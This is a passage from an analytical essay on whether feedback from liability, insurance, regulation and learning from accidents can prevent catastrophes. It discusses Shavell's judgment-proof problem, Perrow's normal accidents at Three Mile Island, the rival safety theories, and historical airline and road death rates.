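Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover. Courts also traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50 percent. Suppose a factory's emissions raise the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130. The chance that the factory caused any particular case is 23 percent, so it pays for none of them. Courts have sometimes made defendants pay in proportion to the probability instead. The factory would then pay 23 percent of the damages in each of the 130 cases, which adds up to the full cost of the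 30 it caused. But the court needs to know how much the factory raised the risk, which may be the hardest thing to find out for a new technology.

### The judgment-proof problem

A producer is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Liability then deters it only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because others would bear most of the loss. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

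Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and can cut that chance to 0.1 percent by spending $50 million a year. Society's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $100 million a year, a saving of $900 million. But if the firm has only $1 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that. Even if a court is certain to hold it liable, its expected payment would fall only from $10 million to $1 million a year, so it would be spending $50 million to save $9 million. The table gives the same calculation for larger firms.

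| Firm's assets | Expected yearly payment at 1% risk | At 0.1% risk | Yearly saving | Worth $50 million to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | No |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million | No |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | Yes |

The precaution becomes worthwhile for the firm once it has about $5.6 billion in assets, far less than the harm it might do. So a wealthy firm may take a cheap precaution even though it could never pay for the whole disaster. If the precaution cost $800 million, society would still benefit overall, but the firm would need $89 billion in assets before the precaution was worthwhile for it.

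Those figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that negligence gives a poor defendant a stronger reason to take care, because a firm that meets the standard isn't liable. If the court requires the $50 million precaution, a firm that takes it avoids the whole expected payment instead of nine-tenths of it. That makes the precaution worthwhile for a firm with $5 billion, but still not for one with $1 billion.

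A firm can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth, so a firm with $1 billion has the same financial reason to prevent $100 billion of harm as to prevent $1 billion. Liability can therefore make a firm careful about ordinary accidents while giving it almost no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe. This is a serious problem for premise 3 of the argument from the safety record, which assumes that feedback strong enough to prevent ordinary accidents will also be strong enough to prevent catastrophes.

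*A* is arguably larger than the balance sheet suggests, because owners also lose their future profits in a bankruptcy and managers lose their jobs. Most managers would also be horrified to kill anyone. Only field evidence can settle how much less careful firms become when they can't pay for the damage. But none of these motives grows in proportion to the harm, since a manager loses the same career whether an accident kills ten people or a million.

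A firm can also deliberately reduce *A* by putting its dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets, or by borrowing heavily from lenders who will collect before accident victims do. Giving victims' claims priority over lenders' claims would make such borrowing less attractive and give lenders a reason to ask about safety before they lend.

### Compulsory insurance

Firms that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against one voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to pay. Governments therefore often make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

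In the example above, a policy for the full $100 billion would cost about $1 billion a year at a risk of 1 percent and $100 million at 0.1 percent, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. The firm could never pay $100 billion in damages, but with insurance it would pay a yearly premium that depends on the risk. The precaution would now save it $900 million a year in premiums, so the firm would spend the $50 million.

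Compulsory liability insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can tell whether they have taken precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that if the insurer can't tell, compulsory cover can make firms less careful, because they no longer risk their own money and careful firms pay the same premiums as careless ones. In his earlier paper, he imagined an electric company with $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't judge how well the company trains its operators, the company may cut the training, whereas without insurance it would have its own $200 million at stake. The boiler insurers avoided this problem by sending inspectors, who could spot defects such as cracked plates.

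Compulsory insurance can also exclude firms that ought to operate. A firm whose benefits will come years later may be unable to pay the premium now, even though those benefits exceed the expected harm. Partly for this reason, Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be less than full cover. A minimum asset requirement can do the same. A chemical plant that might do millions of dollars of damage could have an expected loss of only $100,000. If the law requires $2 million in assets, it shuts out owners who could easily cover that expected loss.

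A more basic difficulty is that a catastrophe may leave the insurer judgment-proof too. Insurers can promise more than any one customer pays them because they cover many separate risks that are unlikely to go wrong together. A single event that does $100 billion of damage, or that strikes all the insured firms at once, could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers also base premiums on past claims, and they have none for a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

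### Punitive damages, taxes and wider liability

Punitive damages, which are greater than the harm, can make up for a low *q*. If a company that dumps toxic waste at night faces only a one in four chance of being held liable, Shavell's rule is to multiply the damages by 1/*q*, in this case four, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm. He would not apply the multiplier to a company whose harm is obvious, because damages that are too high can lead to excessive precautions and discourage useful activities.

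But punitive damages can't make up for a low *A*. If *q* is one half in the $100 billion example, the rule sets damages at $200 billion, but the firm with $1 billion still loses only $1 billion, so the larger judgment doesn't affect its behaviour.

A tax on the risk avoids this limit, because the firm pays it every year whether or not an accident happens. Shavell's example is a release of pollution with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for the harm, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected loss. However, the government has to estimate that loss in advance, whereas a court that applies strict liability can wait for the accident and measure the damage. For a new technology that has never had a serious accident, experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, and their estimates of the correct tax would differ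 by the same factor.

The law can also make a richer party liable, such as the firm's parent company, the contractor that hired it or the bank that lent it money. This helps if the richer party has some control over the danger. A bank that might have to pay can refuse to finance a careless borrower. But it will also charge for the extra risk, which leaves the borrower with fewer assets to lose. Prison can deter a manager whose company has nothing left to lose, but it is expensive for society, and the penalty also has an upper limit.

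### Liability or regulation

Regulation does not depend on the firm's ability to pay for a disaster. In the example, a regulator could require the $50 million precaution and close the plant if the firm refused. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares the two methods on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

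Liability works well when firms understand their own risks better than officials do, because a firm can then choose the cheapest precaution. It also costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, since courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed a firm's assets or when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell thinks practice broadly follows this pattern, with liability governing typical accidents and regulation governing major hazards to health and the environment.

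Two of these tests clearly favor regulating catastrophic risks, because no firm could pay for a catastrophe, and *q* would be zero if the catastrophe destroyed the courts. The saving in administrative cost is also trivial compared with the possible loss. The difficulty is knowledge, because the regulator needs to know which precautions work, and the people who know most usually work for the firm. The steamboat inspectors of 1838, for example, had authority but no criteria. Regulation can also leave a firm too eager to expand, because a firm that obeys every rule still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

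In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell recommends using liability and regulation together because the combination is generally better than either alone. Regulation falls short because officials lack knowledge, and liability falls short because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. With both in place, a regulator can demand the precautions it knows about, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm some reason to take others that only the firm knows about.

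### The cap on nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst case. Congress capped liability at $560 million per accident, with $60 million covered by private insurance and the rest by the federal government. It later replaced most of the federal money with a charge that every reactor operator must pay if damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the private insurance on that reactor. The total available is now roughly $16 billion.

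A cap affects incentives like a shortage of assets does. If *C* is the cap, the smallest of *H*, *A* and *C* limits the expected payment. Shavell notes that ceilings on damages generally lead to too little care and too much of the risky activity. However, a cap doesn't change the incentives of a company whose assets are below it. Shavell's electric company with $200 million could never have paid more than that, so a cap of $560 million does not reduce deterrence. Victims can also collect far more from the shared fund than from a bankrupt utility. The cap matters more for a large reactor manufacturer, which the Act also protects and which might otherwise have had billions to lose.

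The shared charge gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because it may have to help pay for their accidents. But an operator whose reactor fails owes no more of this charge per reactor than a competitor with a perfect record, so the charge gives operators little reason to make their own plants safer. An operator's strongest financial reason to prevent a meltdown is probably that it would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. That loss is part of *u*, and it is the same whether the radiation stays inside the building or reaches a city.

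## Normal accident theory and its rivals

The owner of a reactor has a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, but this helps only if the engineers and operators can see one coming. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, they could not, because several minor faults combined in a way that nobody in the control room understood. Much of the reactor's core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, concluded that some systems will have such accidents, which he called normal accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. If he was right, markets, courts and regulators can't prevent every serious failure by making people more careful.

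### The accident at Three Mile Island

Water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor's core to steam generators, where the heat boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps for the separate supply stopped, probably because water had leaked into the controls of the equipment that purified it. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor shut down within seconds. But the core still needed cooling, because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops.

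Three more things went wrong almost at once:

1. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their pipes. Workers had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights.
2. A relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure in the reactor. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
3. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open, and not what position it was in.

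No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure. As water in the reactor boiled, the steam pushed more water into this tank, so its level rose while the core was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. So they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, which made it harder to pick out the few that mattered. The relief valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone closed the backup valve behind it.

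The accident was a near miss for the public because the reactor building held nearly all the radioactive material. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures and argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. His account somewhat overstates the role of the blocked emergency pipes. Investigators thought the blockage distracted the operators for eight minutes but otherwise had little effect on the outcome. The stuck valve and the misleading instruments caused most of the harm.

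Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, blamed the operators. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), replied that some of the company's experts had shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer. He called such mistakes retrospective errors, because an action looks wrong only after investigators have worked out what was happening. Consultants to the NRC also traced the operators' mistakes to the plant's design, instruments, procedures and training.

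### Complexity and coupling

Perrow blames two properties of the system. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways the designers and operators did not foresee. Complex systems tend to have parts packed close together, equipment that serves several purposes, and instruments that measure important conditions only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is an example. Perrow contrasts complex systems with linear ones, such as assembly lines, where work passes through a visible sequence of steps and a stoppage has predictable effects.

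Engineers can't prepare for every combination of failures because there are too many. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected one or two to be out of position at times. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all to find the dangerous ones. Training therefore covered accidents with one main cause, although most reactor accidents had involved several failures.

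The second property is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. If the water supply failed, the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes. In two designs by other firms, operators had about 15 minutes in one and 30 in the other. Babcock & Wilcox's design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

Perrow combines the two properties in a chart:

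| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents occur in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls them "normal" because they are an inescapable property of such systems, though they can still be rare. A dam is tightly coupled but not very complex, so when it gives way, engineers can understand what broke but can't stop the water. A university produces many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision before much harm is done.

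Perrow argued that managers can't remove this danger by reorganizing, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organization. Tight coupling favours central control, because a failure requires a fast response that follows a fixed plan, and only people at the top can see the whole system. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of a strange combination of small faults, so they need freedom to depart from the plan. Perrow found that risky organizations usually chose central control, and he saw no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

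He therefore proposed that society abandon some systems, reduce others sharply in scale, and redesign the rest to be simpler and more loosely coupled. His threshold for catastrophic potential is low. It includes the potential to kill hundreds of people at once, so most of the events he has in mind would be disasters rather than catastrophes.

### Why backups fail together

Engineers usually protect against a failure by adding a backup. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times:

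0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

But sometimes one cause disables both pumps, such as a flood, a design error or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose 5 percent of each pump's failures have a shared cause that also stops the other pump. The probability that both fail is then

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051.

The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million, roughly fifty times as often as the simple calculation suggests. The table shows what happens if the owner buys a third pump that the same causes can disable.

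| Pumps | Total failures per million demands, if independent | With 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50.0 |

The third pump removes less than 2 percent of the remaining risk. Cutting the share of failures that have a common cause from 5 percent to 1 percent would help far more, reducing total failures of the two-pump system to about 11 in a million.

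Experience is also a slow way to discover the problem. If a hundred plants each need their two emergency pumps ten times a year, and each pump fails about once a century, engineers will see about two pump failures a year across the industry. They will see both pumps at a plant fail together only about once in 20 years.

Three Mile Island had a version of this fault. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six failures, the first being that both emergency water lines were closed when the plant needed them. Having a second line did not protect the plant from whatever led someone to leave both closed.

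Backups can also encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber rings to seal each joint in its booster rockets. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), recount how confidence in the second ring contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather in 1986. The first ring's failure led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups add complexity and don't protect against design errors, but they reject his conclusion that safety measures in general make complex systems more accident-prone. Engineers can make a system safer, and often simpler, by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or by giving two connectors different shapes so that nobody can swap them by mistake.

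### High-reliability theory

While Perrow studied failures, researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that did dangerous work and seldom failed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric utilities, including the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Their work, together with that of the organizational theorist Karl Weick, became known as high-reliability theory. It holds that the right habits and attitudes can prevent the accidents Perrow considered inevitable.

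The researchers found organizations with great technical expertise that gave safety a high priority and looked hard for signs of trouble. Weick and his colleagues later described such organizations as preoccupied with failure and reluctant to accept simple explanations. On the carriers, at least three people shared control of the settings for the gear that catches a landing aircraft, so that one could notice another's mistake. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

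This practice partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central control. Officers run the ship from the top in ordinary conditions, but in an emergency the power to decide moves to the people nearest the danger. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can make only one decision, to stop the landing, which is nearly always safe over open sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. The pilot can't see the whole system, so its designers have to make that choice safe in advance.

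A more serious weakness is that the researchers picked organizations for their good safety records, so the studies don't show that the organizations' habits produced those records. Unsafe organizations might have had many of the same habits. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare safe and unsafe organizations doing similar work, or see whether accidents fell after an organization adopted the habits.

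The organizations were also unusually well placed to be safe. La Porte and a colleague described them as having nearly full knowledge of their technology. Air traffic control had used essentially the same methods for 30 years. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when the main purpose was to launch and land aircraft safely and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime, safety would have had to compete with the mission. At a company selling a new product, safety always has to compete with other goals, and the company knows much less about what could go wrong. Safety also had to compete with deadlines at NASA. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the agency gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

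The best evidence for the theory is probably the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding. In the programme's first 45 years, up to 2009, the Navy lost no submarine to hull failure. But SUBSAFE has one narrow goal, which hardly ever conflicts with the submarine's mission, and the Navy doesn't have to make a profit. So the programme shows that an organization can control a hazard it understands very well, whereas Perrow was mainly concerned with hazards that nobody understands until an accident reveals them.

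### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental explosion. If high-reliability theory applied anywhere, it should have applied there. Sagan expected it to be the better guide, but he changed his mind after studying the records of accidents and near misses.

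One of his cases is the January 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. Foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire, and the crew had to bail out. The conventional explosives in the bombs blew up when the aircraft hit the sea ice, scattering plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The bomber's mission made this accident more dangerous than an ordinary crash. The crew was circling above Thule's radar for detecting Soviet missiles so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base was under attack. If the burning bomber had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in a real attack. The flight, which the military had added as a safeguard against a false alarm, could therefore have caused one.

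Sagan also examined the alerts during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm that warned nearby bases of sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because someone was running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

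These cases fit Perrow's theory closely, because in each one harmless events combined with dangerous results. Sagan also explained why the military learned less from them than high-reliability theory predicts. People in a large organization can attend to only a few of its problems, and each unit has an interest in protecting itself, so units often failed to learn from accidents. Some of the lessons they did draw made matters worse.

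Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, and defenders of high-reliability theory can take this as proof that the safeguards worked. Leveson and colleagues complain that readers can interpret Sagan's cases as either extraordinary luck or a robust defence. The details help to decide some of these cases. The officer on the runway at Volk Field was a defence that worked. At Thule, once the crew had left the bomber, only luck kept it away from the radar.

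### Hopkins's objections

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has criticized the theory for decades. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers very few accidents, uses vague terms, is wrong in parts, and is of little use to policymakers. He also complains that later attempts to bring in power and group interests, such as Sagan's, replace the theory instead of extending it.

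Perrow largely accepts the first objection. He doesn't count *Challenger*, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He calls most failures component failure accidents, meaning something broke and the consequences were predictable. So the theory explains almost none of the disasters that made people interested in it.

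Perrow's explanation for why preventable accidents continue is also about incentives. Managers cut corners to raise production. Investigators prefer to blame operators, because replacing an operator is cheaper than redesigning a plant. The public also bears much of the cost of accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, he describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders, cut its staff of property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to accept riskier properties. Fires and explosions increased, but the company still made a profit. Such an insurer provides none of the supervision that Hartford gave boiler owners.

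Hopkins's second objection is that even Three Mile Island doesn't fit normal accident theory. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins 2001) attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information. There is a lot of evidence for this, much of it from Perrow himself. The same type of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at various plants before the accident. In September 1977 one stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* describes the first 20 minutes there as virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency water, but they found the stuck valve in time, and the reactor was running at only 9 percent of capacity.

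A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated the incident warned his colleagues about the operators' mistake. His superior then wrote a memo pressing the company to send new instructions to every plant with the same equipment. The memo went to the customer service department, where nobody acted on it for months. When an engineer finally asked about it beside a water cooler, the manager said roughly that there was no problem. Separately, an engineer at another utility had described almost exactly how such an accident would unfold. The NRC received his analysis in November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox received it the following April. The company sent the new instructions to all the plants only after the core at Three Mile Island had melted.

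Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety problems every year, and it had no good way to analyse them. This is a fair point about a single odd valve reading, but in the Davis-Besse case the engineers had identified the valve, the operators' mistake and the plants at risk, and had written down what operators should do instead. Three Mile Island therefore looks much more foreseeable than Perrow claimed, though the operators on duty had no way to know what the engineers knew.

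Hopkins is less convincing on policy. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a blog post on his study of an explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, contrasts his approach with Perrow's pessimism. Hopkins favours the safety case, which requires a company to show a regulator how it will identify and control hazards before it may operate. This should catch many component failures and some dangerous combinations of them. But the company can list only the hazards its engineers think of. For the hazards they miss, Perrow's advice to build dangerous plants away from cities, or not at all, is clear enough to act on.

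### Tests of the chart

Leveson and colleagues argue that industries with both complexity and tight coupling don't have more accidents, though they should if those properties cause accidents. Commercial aircraft are in Perrow's most dangerous category and have a very low accident rate, while mining, which ranks low on his chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow can answer that miners die mostly in component failure accidents, and that his theory predicts what kind of accident a system will have, not the total number.

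That answer works only if Perrow can classify a system without looking at its accidents. He admitted in a footnote to his book that he may have inferred the complexity and coupling of some systems partly from how often they failed, which would make the chart circular. Other people classify the same systems differently. Perrow classes most manufacturing as loosely coupled, but Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), which defends much of Perrow's argument, calls an assembly line tightly coupled because one stoppage halts all of it.

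Leveson and colleagues think the basic mistake is to classify whole industries. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Reactor designs also differ, and Perrow himself reports that Canada's reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones, though less efficient. The risk therefore depends on engineers' choices, which they can change in response to feedback.

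Wolf and Berniker tried a more direct test in a 1999 study of the petroleum industry, devising ways to measure complexity and coupling at individual plants so that they could compare them. Perrow considers their results support for his theory. This is better evidence than the chart, because the plants handle similar materials and have similar hazards. But complex refineries may also be larger, with more pipes to leak, so such a test has to separate complexity from size. It also concerns accidents that refineries have fairly often, and it can't show how likely the worst one is.

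### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Leveson and colleagues' main objection to both theories is that a system can be reliable without being safe. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant, for example, may run for years without a breakdown while it poisons its neighbours. Leveson and colleagues think both theories miss this distinction, because Perrow defines an accident as a kind of failure and high-reliability theorists assume that an organization will be safe if every person and part performs reliably.

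The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an example of an accident in which every part worked as specified. The spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, which produced a brief false signal in the sensors that detected landing. Engineers knew that the sensors would do this, but the programmers had been told to treat such a signal as a landing. The software therefore shut off the engines too early, and the craft crashed. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

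Leveson's account improves on Perrow's but doesn't remove the problem. Unforeseen interactions still cause accidents, but they can do so even when no part has broken. A company can therefore meet every specification, pass every inspection of its equipment and still have an unsafe product. Leveson's remedy is to start with the losses people want to avoid, work out what conditions must hold throughout the system to prevent them, and then check that somebody or something enforces each condition. For the lander, one condition is that the engines must keep running until it reaches the ground. Engineers can check this before launch, but only if they understand the system well enough to write down the right conditions.

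### Aloha 243 and the safety of airliners

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks Perrow missed another kind of unavoidable accident. On April 28, 1988, an 18-foot section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane with everyone else alive.

Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to survive a tear of up to 40 inches. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches across, so a crack was supposed to stop at a strap and let the air out gently through a small flap. In tests, Boeing drove 15-inch blades through one pressurized section and pressurized another 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it expected from the aircraft. Neither test revealed a serious problem.

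The Aloha aircraft, unlike the test sections, was 19 years old and had always operated in salt air. Imperfect bonding between its metal sheets had let in salt water, which corroded the sheets and put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around neighbouring rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches. Engineers had believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them first. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false.

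He argues that epistemic accidents are unavoidable because no test can reproduce every real-world condition. Unlike normal accidents, they are likely to happen again until someone finds the cause, since every aircraft built on the same false belief has the same weakness. Engineers also learn something new from them. After Aloha 243, the industry changed how it inspected and maintained ageing aircraft, and as of 2010 there had been no similar accident. If the aircraft had disappeared into the Pacific, others would probably have failed in the same way. Similarly, in 1954 a second Comet broke up a few months after one crashed at sea, before investigators could determine the cause of the first crash.

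Downer uses this to explain why airliners became so safe. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and for decades they were reluctant to replace aluminium with lighter composite materials, because they would have had to give up most of what they had learned about aluminium from earlier crashes. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a process of fifty to seventy years. Downer's history supports LeCun's claim that decades of refinement made jets safe, but it also shows that this refinement came through hundreds of accidents that killed thousands of people. A radically new design can't draw on much of this experience, so it is more likely to have epistemic accidents.

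### What one accident teaches about the next

If a normal accident results from one unlikely combination of events out of millions, preventing that combination leaves almost all the others possible. Downer therefore thinks engineers learn very little from such accidents. They learn from a stuck valve only that valves sometimes stick, which they already knew. He writes that identical reactors could run for thousands of years without repeating the Three Mile Island accident. Three Mile Island is a poor example, because Davis-Besse had nearly the same accident 18 months earlier, and a prompt warning might well have prevented the second one.

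A correction can also create a new danger. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to keep the emergency water running in similar circumstances. Perrow reports that this proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and that the company returned to instructions closer to the old ones. Operators had to choose between two risks before they could know which kind of accident they faced, and a new rule could only change which risk they favoured.

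Investigators may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accident. If they find two unusual conditions at a plant that had an accident, they tend to blame those conditions. They rarely check how many plants had the same conditions and no accident, so they can miss a third condition that made the difference.

Even so, the nuclear industry learned a good deal from Three Mile Island. The NRC lists better control-room instruments, new operator training, stronger requirements for relief valves, at least two resident inspectors for every plant, and programmes to share information about problems. The agency is judging its own work when it says these changes significantly improved safety, but most of them would also help in accidents unlike Three Mile Island. Operators with an accurate picture of the reactor are better able to handle a new combination of faults, and an industry that shares its near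 misses is less likely to ignore a warning like the one at Davis-Besse.

In 1981 Perrow predicted about sixteen additional serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors within five years. His prediction is hard to check because it included near accidents. But the NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, so the record is better than his article suggested.

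Perrow later accepted that designers can reduce the danger. He wrote that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become simpler or gained slack over time, and gave the example of the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. This supports the weak claim well. His theory is a bigger problem for the strong claim, because people usually simplify a system after they have learned from its failures where the trouble is, and a system that nobody fully understands can fail badly before then.

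The harm an accident does depends on more than complexity and coupling. The leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by Perrow's figures, partly because the plant stood beside crowded, flimsy housing and nobody warned the residents. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly in the wrong conditions. Factors that no plant manager controlled, such as wind direction and the number of people nearby, largely saved those communities.

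The damage also depends on whether failures spread from one system to another. Perrow thought the Y2K repairs had probably prevented a worldwide normal accident, which puts him closer to Torres than to Pinker. But he was also reassured that when some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights stopped working in January 2000, the failures did not spread. He concluded that his theory applies best to a single tightly coupled system, such as one reactor or one aircraft, and that the world as a whole was more loosely coupled than he had feared.

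## Accident rates and studies of learning from failure

Perrow accepted that people can make a dangerous system safer over time. The best evidence that they do comes from airlines, roads and workplaces, whose accident records go back at least fifty years and in some cases more than a hundred. These records support the weak claim, although the size of each decline depends on the denominator used to calculate the death rate, and feedback doesn't explain all of the decline.

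### Airlines

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies air safety, measures it by deaths per boarding, the chance that a passenger who gets on a flight will die on it. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), he and Jan Reig Torra calculated this risk for flights worldwide, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives their results:

| Period | Deaths per boarding |
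|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by 97 percent, halving about every nine years.

The latest annual figures are harder to interpret. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, up from 65 in 2024, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four. The crash of an Air India flight at Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths, and without it the rate would have been about 26 per billion.

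Five-year averages are steadier than annual figures. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. It also calculates a "fatality risk", which counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half an accident. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of this risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 0.12 in 2015–2019 and was still 0.12 in 2021–2025. There are too few accidents to tell yet whether progress has stopped or airlines have had worse luck.

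### Roads

The US road death rate since 1900 peaked in 1909 at 45.33 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). It had fallen to 24.08 by 1921 and to 1.19 by 2024, 97 percent below the peak.

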